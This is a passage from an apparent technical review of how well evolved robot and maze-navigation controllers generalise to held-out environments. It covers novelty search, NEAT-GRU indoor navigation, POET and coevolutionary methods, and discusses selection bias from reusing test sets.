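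In *Evolving Generalised Maze Solvers* (2015), Shorten and Nitschke evolved controllers in 100 training mazes on a 13 by 13 grid. They kept the same mazes throughout the run, whereas an indoor-navigation experiment used new ones every generation. They compared selection for novelty, selection for fitness and a hybrid of the two, then tested controllers in 10,000 new mazes on a larger 21 by 21 grid.

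| Selection | Controllers tested | Average number of new mazes solved | Controllers that solved all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 17 | 9,954 | 9 |
| Hybrid | 18 | 9,911 | 10 |
| Fitness | 10 | 9,735 | 1 |

Even the controllers evolved for fitness solved more than 97% of the new mazes. They failed in 265 on average, nearly six times the novelty controllers' average of 46. The difference in perfect scores is also large, but the groups are small. A Fisher exact test comparing one perfect score in ten with nine in 17 gives a p-value of about 0.04.

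Shorten and Nitschke tested only controllers that had solved all 100 training mazes. The averages therefore describe each method's successful controllers, not the result of a typical run. A method that rarely solves the whole training set might still do very well on the test, because only its few successes are counted. An engineer choosing a method would need to know both how often it succeeds in training and how well its successful controllers generalise.

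Every controller selected for testing had a training score of 100%. The generalisation gaps were about 0.5 percentage points for novelty, 0.9 for the hybrid and 2.7 for fitness. Part of each gap may be selection bias, since a controller that solves 97% of mazes has about a 5% chance of solving 100 random ones. The larger grid may also have made the test mazes harder. Testing on new mazes with the original 13 by 13 grid would have helped to separate these explanations.

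In this experiment, a fixed set of training environments clearly produced general behaviour. Baxter's work had left open whether that was possible. As with the lamps in the ten-junction maze, one simple rule could solve every training maze.

### Why following a wall is enough

The rule is to keep following the wall on one side. At each junction, a robot following the wall on its right turns right if it can, goes straight if it can't, and turns left if both ways are blocked. At a dead end it turns left twice and goes back. The robot needs no map, no memory of earlier junctions and no information about the goal.

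This works in every maze without loops, given enough time. In such a maze, only one route connects any two places, so a side passage can't lead back to the junction by another route. The robot explores everything beyond the first opening, returns to the junction, and continues with the next. It eventually passes through every opening once in each direction and visits every cell, so it must find the goal.

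A maze with n cells and no loops has n − 1 openings between neighbouring cells, so the full tour takes 2(n − 1) moves. If every grid square were a cell, the tour would take 336 moves on the 13 by 13 grid and 880 on the 21 by 21 grid. A wall-follower that works on the small grid therefore only needs more time to work on the large one.

The mazes in Shorten and Nitschke's test had no loops, so a controller could solve them just by following walls. This would still be a general skill, but the 10,000 test mazes would then all check the same rule. They provide a very precise estimate of how reliably a controller follows the rule and can expose rare errors, such as losing the wall at a sharp corner, but they can't show whether the controller could do anything more complicated.

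The wall-following rule can fail in a maze with loops. Suppose a corridor runs round a solid block, and the goal is at the end of a side passage leading outwards. A robot that keeps the block on its right will circle for ever, passing the side passage on every lap. To get out, it has to do something else, such as detect that it has returned to the same place, or leave the wall when its sensors indicate that the goal is in another direction.

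Testing the same controllers in mazes with loops would therefore distinguish pure wall-followers from controllers with a broader method. Failure would not be surprising, because wall-following already earns a perfect score in loop-free mazes, so training in them creates little selection pressure for anything better. An experimenter who wanted the broader method would need loops in the training mazes too.

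### Which starting places to train on

Two related studies used a maze that an agent cannot solve just by following the outer wall. The first, *Generalization in Maze Navigation Using Grammatical Evolution and Novelty Search* (Urbano, Naredo and Trujillo, 2014), kept the maze and the goal fixed and varied the agent's starting square and direction. The goal sits behind an inner wall that, from the paper's description, appears to stand apart from the outer one, so an agent that only followed the outer wall would circle the maze without finding the goal.

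The agent can detect a wall directly ahead, to its left or to its right, but it can't sense the goal. It can move forward or turn. Urbano and colleagues evolved its programs with grammatical evolution. In this method, a genome is a string of numbers used to pick rules from a grammar, and those rules build the program. The program repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of moves.

Twelve starts were picked by hand, and 100 others were drawn at random for testing. With a limit of 100 moves, no method produced a program that worked from all the test starts, but with 500 moves, some did. One of these programs contains only two checks for walls.

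When Urbano and colleagues trained programs from a single start, the choice of start greatly affected how well they generalised. From six of the 12 starts, even random search almost always found a program that reached the goal. Programs trained on these easy starts rarely generalised, and with novelty search at most 4% of runs from any of them passed the whole test. Training on the four hardest starts, where random search succeeded in at most 10% of runs, gave better results, with 8% to 13% of novelty search runs passing. A program can solve an easy start with a short sequence of moves that happens to end at the goal, but from a hard start it probably has to search more of the maze.

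Training on all 12 starts together helped much more:

| Selection | Runs that solved all 12 training starts | Runs that solved all 100 test starts |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 61% | 41% |
| Fitness | 22% | 13% |
| Random | 1% | 0% |

Urbano and colleagues suggest that fitness-based runs got stuck because a program could get a good average score from the easy starts alone. The table supports this, since most fitness-based runs never solved the training set. Assuming that every run that passed the test had also solved the training set, about two-thirds of the novelty runs that solved the training set generalised, compared with about 59% of the fitness-based runs that solved it. Most of novelty search's advantage therefore came from solving the training starts more often, as in Velez and Clune's experiment. But in Shorten and Nitschke's mazes, novelty search did better even among controllers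 with perfect training scores.

In *The training set and generalization in grammatical evolution for autonomous agent navigation*, Naredo, Urbano and Trujillo (2017) then varied the size of the training set, whether the starts were chosen by hand or at random, and whether they stayed fixed or changed every generation. Naredo's doctoral thesis, *Genetic Programming Based on Novelty Search* (2016), has the full results. The table gives the average percentage of the 100 test starts from which a run's best program reached the goal, for random training starts and a limit of 600 moves.

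| Training starts | Novelty, fixed | Novelty, redrawn | Fitness, fixed | Fitness, redrawn | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| 2 | 56% | 45% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 92% | 92% | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| 12 | 94% | 94% | 66% | 29% | 8% |
| 24 | 94% | 92% | 75% | 49% | 13% |
| 48 | 95% | 96% | 78% | 58% | 13% |
| 60 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 58% | 15% |

Novelty search needed only six starts to exceed 90%, and more starts added little. Fitness-based search never reached 80%, even with 60 starts. Every run tried 250 programs in each of 50 generations, so a run with 60 starts took ten times as many trials as one with six.

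Naredo expected redrawing the starts to help, but it made no difference to novelty search with six or more starts, and it made fitness-based search much worse. Panait and Luke, by contrast, usually found redrawn cases better than fixed ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Naredo's runs lasted only 50 generations, which left little time for the effects to average out when a new set of starts changed which programs scored well. The mixture of easy and hard starts would make this worse, because programs that can find the goal only from easy starts would score well in a generation where most starts were easy.

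With only one start, redrawing it also hurt novelty search, perhaps partly because of how a run picks its final program. In fitness-based runs with a single start, the average training score was 0.97 when the start was redrawn and 0.71 when it was fixed. This suggests that the winning score often came from a generation that happened to draw an easy start, and programs that solve easy starts tend not to generalise.

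Training and test starts can overlap, since the maze has 766 free squares and four directions, or 3,064 possible starts. Naredo estimates that fewer than 2% of the test starts would also appear in a training set of 60, which is about right for a fixed set. But a run that draws 60 new starts in each of 50 generations will use about 62% of all possible starts, so most of the test starts would have influenced selection at some point. This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much, since redrawing the starts each generation did no better than keeping them fixed.

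Naredo concluded that choosing starts by hand introduces a harmful bias. Novelty search had a success rate of 68% with 12 hand-picked starts and 94% with 12 random ones. The 68% is probably the share of runs that passed the entire test, as in the 2014 study. It can't be the share of test starts from which the programs reached the goal, because that share was at least 86%. A program scores 1 for a start from which it reaches the goal and at most 0.5 for any other, since it ends at least one square away, and the average test score with hand-picked starts was 0.93. By average test score, the two sets were nearly equal for novelty search, at 0.93 and 0.95. For fitness-based search, random starts were better than hand-picked ones when fixed (0.70 against 0.53) but worse when redrawn (0.36).

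All these tests took place in the training maze, so they measured generalisation only to new starting places. In a later study, *General controllers evolved through grammatical evolution with a divergent search* (2020), Naredo, Ryan and colleagues used novelty search to train agents on six samples in one simple environment. They report that the agents generalised to related environments of increasing difficulty.

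### A network that sorts its sensor readings

Moshaiov and Zadok (2020), in *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counterpropagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation*, tried to encourage generality by changing the controller rather than the training set or the selection rule. An ordinary feed-forward network converts sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. Their counter-propagation network first assigns the readings to one of nine groups, each representing a typical situation such as a narrow corridor, and then looks up the wheel speeds for that group. If a new maze consists of familiar situations in a different order, the same responses should still work.

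The simulated robot had eight sensors for walls and eight for targets. Moshaiov and Zadok evolved controllers in one maze with 13 targets and four starting points, using one score for fast, straight driving away from walls and another for reaching targets. They selected for each score separately and for both together. The test maze had very different walls, a new start and a single target at the far end.

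Counter-propagation controllers from several runs reached the target in the new maze without further evolution, provided their training had rewarded reaching targets. None of the feed-forward controllers did. Moshaiov and Zadok conclude that grouping the sensor readings was the main reason. They can rule out using two scores as the cause, because counter-propagation controllers evolved only to reach targets also succeeded.

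But the two kinds of network were also trained differently. The feed-forward networks evolved by a standard procedure. The counter-propagation networks spent their first 50 generations in four separate groups, one for each starting point, and adjusted their categories while driving through the maze before each scored trial. They also reached more targets in training, with a median score of 2.1 against 1.8 for the feed-forward networks. Their success in the new maze could therefore be partly due to the training procedure, or to their being better navigators generally. The test was a single journey in one maze, so it can't show how often either kind of controller would succeed elsewhere.

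Moshaiov and Zadok also let the trained counter-propagation controllers continue evolving in the test maze and compared them with a population that started there from random weights. After 300 generations, the random population still scored well below what the trained controllers had reached after 50. Those trained controllers had evolved for 350 generations in total, including 300 in the first maze, so the earlier training was at least as useful as a similar amount of evolution in the test maze.

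## Indoor navigation with ten new mazes each generation and 209 test layouts

Moshaiov and Zadok tested their controllers on a single journey in one new maze. Butterworth, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies Using Gated Recurrent Units in NEAT*, trained theirs on ten new mazes each generation and used 209 test layouts. They wanted to know whether evolution could produce better indoor navigators than a hand-written algorithm for robots too small to carry the computing power needed to build maps, and whether memory units would help.

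### The robot and the buildings

The robot is a simulated Foot-bot, a wheeled robot common in swarm research. Its controller receives 15 readings, 12 of them from proximity sensors spaced evenly around the body, which detect walls up to 20 cm away. Of the other three, one gives the distance to the target and two give its direction, measured clockwise and counter-clockwise from the robot's front. The controller therefore always receives the target's location, but no information about walls beyond the sensors' range. Its two outputs set the speeds of the left and right wheels.

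The layouts come from a generator that McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018) built for *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*. It works on a coarse grid, in four steps:

1. Two random walkers set out, one from the robot's starting place and one from the target. Each goes straight on or turns at random, and leaves a corridor behind it.
2. The walkers stop when corridors fill 40% of the grid. If the corridors do not connect the start with the target, the generator begins again.
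3. The generator adds walls along the corridors. The remaining areas become rooms, and it divides any that are too large.
4. It opens doorways at random places between the corridors and the rooms.

Each maze resembles an office floor of 14 by 14 metres, and the robot has 300 simulated seconds to reach the target. Rooms are the main difficulty, because a robot that heads towards the target can enter one, reach the far wall and go in circles. Wall-following, which solves any loop-free maze, almost never worked here because the target is usually away from the walls.

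Butterworth and colleagues took the 209 test layouts from the earlier study by McGuire and colleagues, who mention only 200. Butterworth's team generated the training mazes with the same settings, so the 209 layouts test the controllers on mazes from the same generator used in training.

### Rewarding short paths that reach the target

A good controller should reach the target often and by a short route. Butterworth and colleagues first used a weighted sum of these two aims, but evolution optimized only one of them, whatever the weights. It produced either wall-followers that reached many targets by long detours or controllers that drove straight at the target and often got stuck in rooms.

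They then chose a rule that rewards a short path only if the robot arrives:

$$f=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{l}} & \text{if the robot reaches the target}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here l is the length of the robot's path divided by the length of the shortest possible path. The shortest path scores 1, a path four times as long scores 0.5, and a failure scores 0. A robot that crashes into a wall keeps a tenth of its score.

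In a doctoral thesis, *Manifolds & Memory*, Butterworth (2023) adds that a controller's fitness was the median of its ten scores. This is the average of the fifth and sixth highest, so a controller that scores 0.8 in every maze it solves has a fitness of 0.8 whether it solves six mazes or all ten. By contrast, a single zero reduced Edlund and colleagues' geometric mean to zero. The median should therefore favour short paths in typical mazes over solving every maze.

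The median is hard to reconcile with Butterworth's statement in the thesis that the rule occurred to the researchers because a few controllers in the first generation reached at least one of the ten targets by chance. With a median, a controller that solves fewer than five mazes has a fitness of zero, so evolution could have started only if some early controllers solved at least five.

### Ten mazes shared by a whole generation

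Each run had a population of 150 controllers and lasted 1,000 generations. All 150 controllers in a generation ran the same ten mazes, and each new generation got ten new ones. A run therefore used 10,000 mazes and 1.5 million trials. A real robot could have taken up to 14 years to complete those trials.

Testing every controller on the same mazes makes the ranking fair, because none can win by getting easier mazes.

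Strens and Moore studied the same idea in reinforcement learning. In *Direct Policy Search Using Paired Statistical Tests* (2001), they examined Pegasus, a method that compares controllers using fixed starting states and fixed sequences of random numbers. They found that such paired comparisons can improve the search, but that changing the scenarios during learning can produce controllers that generalise better. Their follow-up, *Policy Search using Paired Comparisons* (2002), describes the problem with Pegasus as a form of over-fitting and reports that pairing also helps differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm. The indoor experiment combines paired comparisons with changing scenarios, since every controller in a generation is tested on the same mazes and the next generation gets new ones.

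The ten shared mazes may still be unrepresentative. If few of them have rooms on the way to the target, controllers that drive straight at it will rank highly, and the ranking will be fair only for those ten mazes. Fitness is also hard to compare between generations, because a rise may only mean that the new mazes are easier. Butterworth and colleagues knew this when they chose which controllers to test.

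They did not run a comparison with fixed mazes, so the results don't show how much replacing the mazes contributed. The same is true of the experiments that replaced the maze every 100 generations.

### The hand-written competitor

The standard of comparison was I-Bug, one of a family of "bug algorithms" that navigate without a map by alternating between heading for the target and following walls. The robot needs to sense the strength of a signal from the target, whether it is touching a wall, and whether it is facing the target. It works as follows:

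1. Turn to face the target and drive straight ahead.
2. On meeting a wall, store the signal strength at that point.
3. Follow the wall, keeping it on the left, until the signal stops getting stronger and begins to weaken.
4. If the signal at this peak is stronger than the stored value, return to step 1. Otherwise, continue along the wall to the next peak.

The comparison in step 4 prevents the endless loops that trap simpler rules. Taylor and Lavalle, in *Intensity-Based Navigation with Global Guarantees*, prove that the robot always reaches the target if a route exists. The robot leaves a wall only from a point closer to the target than where it reached that wall, so it reaches each new wall closer to the target than the last. It also can't stay trapped at one obstacle, because the obstacle itself never blocks the way to the target from the point on it closest to the target.

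The proof assumes perfect sensing and unlimited time. In the simulation, I-Bug reached the target in 195 of the 209 layouts, so its 14 failures must come from the time limit or from imperfect sensing and wall-following. It failed in these layouts even though its robot had 24 proximity sensors with a range of two metres, which Butterworth and colleagues chose because their hand-written wall-following worked better with them.

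### What evolution produced

Butterworth and colleagues evolved two kinds of network, with 20 runs of each. One kind came from ordinary NEAT, which starts with no hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs) and adds units and connections by mutation. The other came from NEAT-GRU, a version that can also add gated recurrent units. A gated recurrent unit stores a value, and its gate controls how much of that value to keep at each step, so the unit can hold information for a long time. According to the thesis, neither version used crossover, which removes one possible difference between them.

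A run counted as a success if at least one of its tested controllers solved more layouts than I-Bug and had a shorter average path relative to the shortest possible one. Ten of the 20 NEAT-GRU runs succeeded, compared with three of the 20 runs with ordinary networks. A Fisher exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the advantage of memory units is probably real. Two NEAT-GRU runs also beat I-Bug on the median path, which no run with ordinary networks did.

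The table compares I-Bug with three evolved controllers. Path lengths are multiples of the shortest possible path.

| Controller | Layouts solved (of 209) | Mean path | Median path |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-Bug | 195 (93.3%) | 2.42 | 1.69 |
| G8, from NEAT-GRU | 203 (97.1%) | 2.35 | 2.02 |
| G89, from NEAT-GRU | 196 (93.8%) | 1.90 | 1.55 |
| Network with no hidden units | 189 (90.4%) | 2.1 | – |

G8 navigates more reliably than G89 but less efficiently. G89 succeeded in only one more layout than I-Bug, which is no evidence that it is more reliable, but its mean path is 21% shorter. Part of that difference may come from failed trials if the averages include them, as McGuire and colleagues' did, because a robot that circles until time runs out adds a very long path. However, G89's median path is also shorter than I-Bug's, and a few failures would barely affect the median.

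G8's lead of eight layouts is harder to judge because Butterworth and colleagues do not report how many layouts both controllers failed. An exact test for paired results would give a p-value of about 0.008 if G8's six failures were all among I-Bug's 14, and about 0.12 if the two failed in entirely different layouts.

The comparison also systematically favours the evolved controllers, because each run trained on 10,000 layouts from this generator, whereas Taylor and Lavalle designed I-Bug to work among any obstacles. An evolved controller could rely on typical corridor widths or room sizes. Testing in much larger buildings might reverse the ranking, because I-Bug's guarantee would still hold, given enough time and good sensors, and the evolved controllers have none.

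### How little memory the layouts require

The network with no hidden units solved only six layouts fewer than I-Bug. Such a network calculates each wheel speed as little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. NEAT can add feedback connections from the outputs, so the network may have had a little memory, but it could hardly have planned a route or remembered which rooms it had visited.

McGuire and colleagues' earlier study of bug algorithms had suggested that memory mattered more. The simplest algorithm, which has no memory and leaves a wall whenever the way towards the target is free, reached the target in about 60% of layouts, while four algorithms that stored distances or positions reached it in about 90%. The evolved network matched those four, so the simplest algorithm's low score must have been partly due to its rule for leaving walls and not only to its lack of memory.

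Butterworth and colleagues conclude that these layouts, and probably many real buildings, do not require much cognition. A score above 90% is therefore good evidence that a controller can get around obstacles in unfamiliar layouts while heading roughly towards the target, but not that it has more sophisticated abilities, such as recognising a place or planning a detour. The remaining 10% of layouts may require more, but there are only about 20 of them on which to distinguish a simple controller from a perfect one.

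### Choosing the winners by their test scores

Every 25 generations, Butterworth and colleagues ran six controllers through all 209 layouts. These were the best three of the current generation, the best two of the previous one and the best of the one before that. The team included controllers from earlier generations in case the current ten mazes were unrepresentative. In 1,000 generations, this comes to as many as 240 controllers per run, and 4,800 over the 20 runs of each method.

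The scores on the 209 layouts did not affect which controllers reproduced, but the researchers used them to choose which controllers to report. Under the definitions given at the start, this makes the layouts a validation set. G8's score of 203 was picked out from many scores, so it probably overestimates the controller's true ability.

The possible size of the bias follows from the number of layouts. A controller with a true success rate of 93% would solve about 194 of 209 on average, and the standard error of its measured rate is

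$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93\times 0.07}{209}}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The highest of 240 independent scores from a normal distribution lies about 2.8 standard errors above the mean, and 2.8 × 1.8 is about 5 points. The normal approximation slightly overstates the effect, because no controller can solve more than 209 layouts. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 4.4 points.

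On that calculation, if 240 controllers were all no better than I-Bug, the best of them would solve 203.6 layouts on average. G8 solved 203, so luck in a single run could in principle explain its whole lead. With 4,800 independent controllers, the expected best would be nearly 206.

These figures are rough upper limits, because the 240 controllers are far from independent. The six tested together come from three consecutive generations and are often close relatives, so they succeed and fail in many of the same layouts. Butterworth and colleagues noticed that several winners from the same run behaved alike. If the 240 were equivalent to only ten independent controllers, the expected overestimate would fall to about 2.6 points. Many controllers tested early in a run were probably too weak to compete for the highest score, which would also reduce the overestimate.

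Researchers have found the same protection in image recognition, where many teams have reused the same test sets for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a test set stays useful for longer when the models tested on it are similar. We can't use this result to calculate a correction for G8, because the evidence comes from image classifiers and we don't know how similar the evolved controllers were.

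The bias also affects the number of successful runs. If a run's controllers truly solved only 90% of layouts, fewer than I-Bug, at least one of 240 independent attempts would almost certainly score above 195. Success was harder than this because the same controller also needed a shorter average path, but the count of ten successful runs in 20 is probably still too high. I-Bug had no similar advantage because it was a fixed algorithm with only one score.

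The comparison between the two kinds of network is more reliable, since both had the same number of attempts. The finding about path length is also more reliable. Butterworth and colleagues report that some controllers had significantly shorter paths than I-Bug (p < 0.0001). Multiplying this limit by 240, a strict correction for the number of controllers tested in one run, gives 0.024, which is still significant. Multiplying it by 4,800 gives 0.48, which would not be significant, but the true p-value may be far below the reported limit.

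### A third set of layouts

A third set of layouts would have removed the problem. The researchers could still have used the 209 layouts to choose one controller from each run, then tested each chosen controller once on newly generated layouts. Any luck that helped a controller score best on the 209 would not have carried over to the new ones. Panait and Luke had already taken this precaution with their artificial ants.

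Testing on new layouts would have taken little extra work, because the generator can produce as many as needed. Running 20 chosen controllers through 1,000 new layouts takes 20,000 trials, just over 1% of the trials used to train a single run. The standard error at a true rate of 93% would fall to 0.8 points. Running I-Bug on the same layouts would also make the comparison paired, so differences in layout difficulty would cancel out.

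The number of successful runs would be free of selection bias only if it were based on the new scores. If the researchers tested several controllers from each run on the new layouts and again counted the run as a success when any of them beat I-Bug, those layouts would become another validation set.

### Finding a target from distance alone

In a second task, Butterworth and colleagues removed the direction and proximity sensors. The controller received only the robot's distance from the target, so it had to move and use the change in distance to determine which way to turn. They also simplified the environment to an empty, walled square of 10 by 10 metres. The robot started in the corner opposite the target, and each trial lasted 80 seconds.

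The fitness rule from the first task gave evolution nothing to work with, because no controller in the first generation reached the target. The researchers replaced it with

$$f=(L-d)^3$$

where L is the diagonal of the square and d is the robot's final distance from the target. Every controller had five trials, each with the robot facing a different way at the start. All ten NEAT-GRU runs produced a controller that reached the target from all five orientations, and none of the ten ordinary runs did. This is much stronger evidence for the value of memory units than the first task provided.

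The final score was measured on the same five orientations used in training, so it is not evidence of generalisation. The researchers varied the orientation to prevent controllers from memorising a path. This does rule out a fixed list of wheel movements, which would trace the same path rotated in five directions, only one of which could lead to the target.

A controller could still have adapted to the setting in other ways. For example, the starting distance was always about 14 metres, so a controller could have learned to make a particular turn when the reading fell to 12. A held-out test would need at least new orientations, and preferably new positions for the robot and the target. Butterworth describes a later master's project by Ruben Broekx at KU Leuven that included generalisation experiments on this task. In those experiments, gated recurrent units did slightly better than long short-term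 memory units, a related design with more parameters to evolve.

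## Training environments that evolve together with the controllers

Butterworth and colleagues gave each generation ten new mazes, but generated them without regard to how well the controllers were doing. If every controller fails in the new mazes or solves them easily, the scores provide very little basis for selecting one controller over another. Coevolution is meant to avoid this by having the search choose the next environments along with the next controllers, usually with the aim of finding environments that are hard but solvable.

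However many environments the search creates, they all influence selection, so the controllers still need a held-out test.

### Starting places that spread as the robot improves

An early version of the idea changed only the robot's starting position. Berlanga, Sanchis and colleagues (2002), in *Neural Network Controller against Environment*, evolved a controller for a simulated Khepera robot that had to reach a light while avoiding obstacles. The controller's ten weights connected five inputs directly to the two wheels. The obstacles and the light stayed in place throughout a run.

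Each controller had its own set of starting positions and directions. When two controllers reproduced, they exchanged some of their starts, and the algorithm made the rest by shifting existing starts at random. The typical size of a shift depended on the controller's score f, which ran from 0 (perfect) to 65,000 (worst). The published formula simplifies to approximately

$$\theta(f)\approx 400\,e^{-21.2f/65000}$$

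In an arena of 500 by 500 units, a controller with half the worst score had its starting positions shifted by only about 0.01 units. The shifts grew to 2 units at a quarter of the worst score and to 48 at a tenth. A controller therefore practised from nearly the same places until it could reach the light, and then from places further and further away.

This makes training more varied, but it doesn't select hard starts. Each controller has its own set of starts, which survives or disappears with it. A controller can therefore win because its starts were easier, and those easy starts then survive too.

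Berlanga and colleagues compared these controllers with others evolved from one fixed start. They tested both kinds from 1,000 random starts over six obstacle layouts. On average, the controllers trained with evolving starts reached the light in 82% of trials, and those trained with a fixed start reached it in 39%.

In the full results, controllers trained with evolving starts had an average success rate of 84% in the layout they trained in and 82% in the other five. Controllers trained in an empty arena still reached the light about 75% of the time in the five layouts with obstacles. With only ten weights, a controller can store little information about a layout however it is trained.

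Controllers trained from a fixed start in the same empty arena did worst. They reached the light in only 2% of trials, even without obstacles. In training they started in a corner, probably facing the light, so driving straight ahead would have been enough to reach it.

It is less clear that coevolution caused the improvement, because every controller with evolving starts ran from several places in each generation, while the others ran from one. Urbano and colleagues later found that training from 12 fixed starts instead of one helped a great deal. Berlanga and colleagues did not try several random starts per generation, a comparison that would have shown whether the gradual spreading mattered.

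### Mazes and solvers that keep each other in the population

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) describes a method that evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. Neither population has a fitness score to maximise. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it.

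The second condition excludes unsolvable mazes. Over a single run, the mazes became more complex, and the method produced a wide range of layouts and successful paths.

Under this rule, a network needs to solve only one maze to survive, so memorising a route is enough. But the rule does put some indirect pressure on networks to cope with change, because a mutated maze can enter the population only if an existing network can solve it. If every network held a fixed list of turns that worked in exactly one maze, no maze with a different solution could enter. This pressure is weak, however, because a maze can also grow more complicated in places that the memorised route never visits.

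A network also gains nothing from solving its maze more efficiently, and the method deletes any maze that is slightly too hard for the current networks, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little more training. The next method, POET, was designed to remove both limitations.

### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker's network receives 24 readings, ten of them distances to the terrain, and drives four joints. A few settings determine stump height, gap width, the size and number of steps, and ground roughness. A stored random seed fixes the exact obstacles, so a course is identical every time. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

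A run begins with flat ground and a random network. It builds up a list of up to 20 active courses, each with its own controller, by repeating three operations:

1. **Creating courses.** A course can have offspring once its controller scores 200 on it. The algorithm changes the settings at random, draws a new seed and tries an existing controller on the result. It accepts the new course only if the score is between 50 and 300, and prefers courses unlike earlier ones. When the list is full, the oldest courses leave.
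2. **Optimising controllers.** Each controller trains on its own course with an evolution strategy, explained below.
3. **Transferring controllers.** At intervals, the algorithm tries every controller on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor does better than the course's own controller, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The evolution strategy keeps one vector of network weights, w, for each controller. At every step it tests 512 randomly altered copies and moves w towards the alterations that scored well:

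$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(w+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here n is 512, E is the score on the course, ε_i is a random direction, σ sets the size of the alterations, and α sets the size of the step.

Transferring walkers between courses turned out to be essential. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to move on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one. With the same amount of training, the kneeling gait scored 309 on the flat course and the upright one scored 349. In three runs without transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses, which combine high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

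Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, changed the measure of how different two courses are. The original compared their settings, which works only if somebody has chosen the right settings in advance. The new measure runs all the controllers on a course, ranks them by score and converts the ranks to numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. With five controllers these are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If two courses rank the five in the same order, their distance is 0, however different they look. If the second reverses the order, the distance is

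$$\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2+0^2+0.5^2+1^2}\approx 1.58$$

A course therefore counts as new if different controllers do well on it. This measure no longer depends on fixed settings, so the terrain could come from a second evolving network that gives the height of the ground at every point.

The 2020 version also made transfers harder. To replace the local controller, a controller from another course now has to beat the best of the local controller's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. Previously, a good controller could be replaced because of one bad fluctuation in its score. The stricter rule produced equally hard and varied courses with about 80% of the computation.

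### What the walkers were and were not tested on

Most of the evidence for POET comes from testing whether other methods can solve its courses. In the first study, Wang and colleagues trained new networks directly on three of the courses, five times each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solved. Training on gradually harder courses leading up to the target also failed for the harder targets. The 2020 study repeated both comparisons on 15 new courses, with similar results for those that POET had solved in the middle or at the end of a run.

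These comparisons show that POET is good at solving hard courses, but every course in them came from POET's own training. In the nearest thing to an outside test in the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues randomly chose 3,000 combinations of settings and measured the distance from each to the most similar course that POET had solved. The solved courses covered the range of possible settings much better with transfers than without. But no controller walked on any of the 3,000 courses, so the result reflects the variety of the training environments, not how well the controllers generalize.

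A simple held-out test would have been to regenerate a course with the same settings and a new random seed. The stumps would be just as high but in different places, which would expose a walker that had fitted its stride to their positions.

About half of the attempts to replace an environment's controller with one from another environment succeeded, which is some evidence that skills carried over. But these transfers are hard to interpret as a test, because each attempt took the best of all the candidates, allowed it a step of training, and compared the result with a local controller that might have been poor.

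In their 2020 study, Wang and colleagues tested controllers across the first 80 courses created and solved in one run, and found that the controllers tended to be specialised. Their aim was to keep inventing and solving problems, and a separate controller for each problem serves that aim well. But someone who needs a single walker for unfamiliar ground would still have to decide which of POET's controllers to use.

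### Unsupervised environment design

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed similar methods, called unsupervised environment design, usually to train one agent that copes with many environments. The experimenter specifies what can vary, such as the size of a grid and the positions of its walls, and an algorithm chooses the values for the agent's next training environment.

The most direct way to make training hard is to choose the environment in which the agent scores lowest. An impossible maze always gives the lowest score, so this can fill the training with tasks that teach nothing. A better target is regret, the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own. If U_θ(π) is the score of controller π in environment θ, and π*_θ is the best controller for that environment, then

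$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi)$$

Suppose reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores 0. An impossible maze has a regret of 0, because even the best controller fails. A maze that the agent already solves also has a regret of 0. Regret is 1 only when the agent fails a maze that another controller could solve. In practice nobody knows the best controller, so the algorithms have to estimate its score.

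*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a doctoral thesis, compares several such methods with POET. PAIRED trains a generator to produce environments with high regret. Prioritized level replay generates environments at random and revisits those with high regret. ACCEL also mutates the environments it keeps, which makes it the closest of the three to an evolutionary algorithm. The thesis classifies all three as producing generalists and POET as producing specialists.

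It also tests ACCEL's agents on six extremely challenging courses created by POET, which proved difficult for them. The thesis takes this as a sign of the advantages of specialists. But the comparison favours POET, because a POET run had solved each course before anyone chose it for the test, while the courses were held out for ACCEL's agents. A fair comparison would test both kinds of controller on courses from neither method.

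### COvolve

In *COvolve* (2026), Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to write both the environments and the controllers as Python programs. They applied it to grid mazes with keys and locked doors (MiniGrid), to steering a disc around obstacles, and to driving in a simulated town. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several altered versions of an existing controller. The one that does best in the newest environment joins the archive of controllers.
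2. Every controller in the archive runs in every environment so far, 100 times each.
3. From these success rates, the algorithm calculates how often to use each controller so that the lowest average success rate in any environment is as high as possible.
4. The model writes several altered versions of the newest environment. The one in which this mixture of controllers does worst joins the archive of environments.

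Checks written in advance reject environments without a solution, so the search can minimise the score without ending up with impossible mazes.

The third step is meant to counter forgetting, in which a controller adapted to the newest environment stops working in older ones. Suppose the archive holds two controllers with these success rates:

| Controller | Older environment | Newer environment |
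|---|---|---|
| Older | 100% | 20% |
| Newer | 40% | 90% |
| Each used half the time | 70% | 55% |
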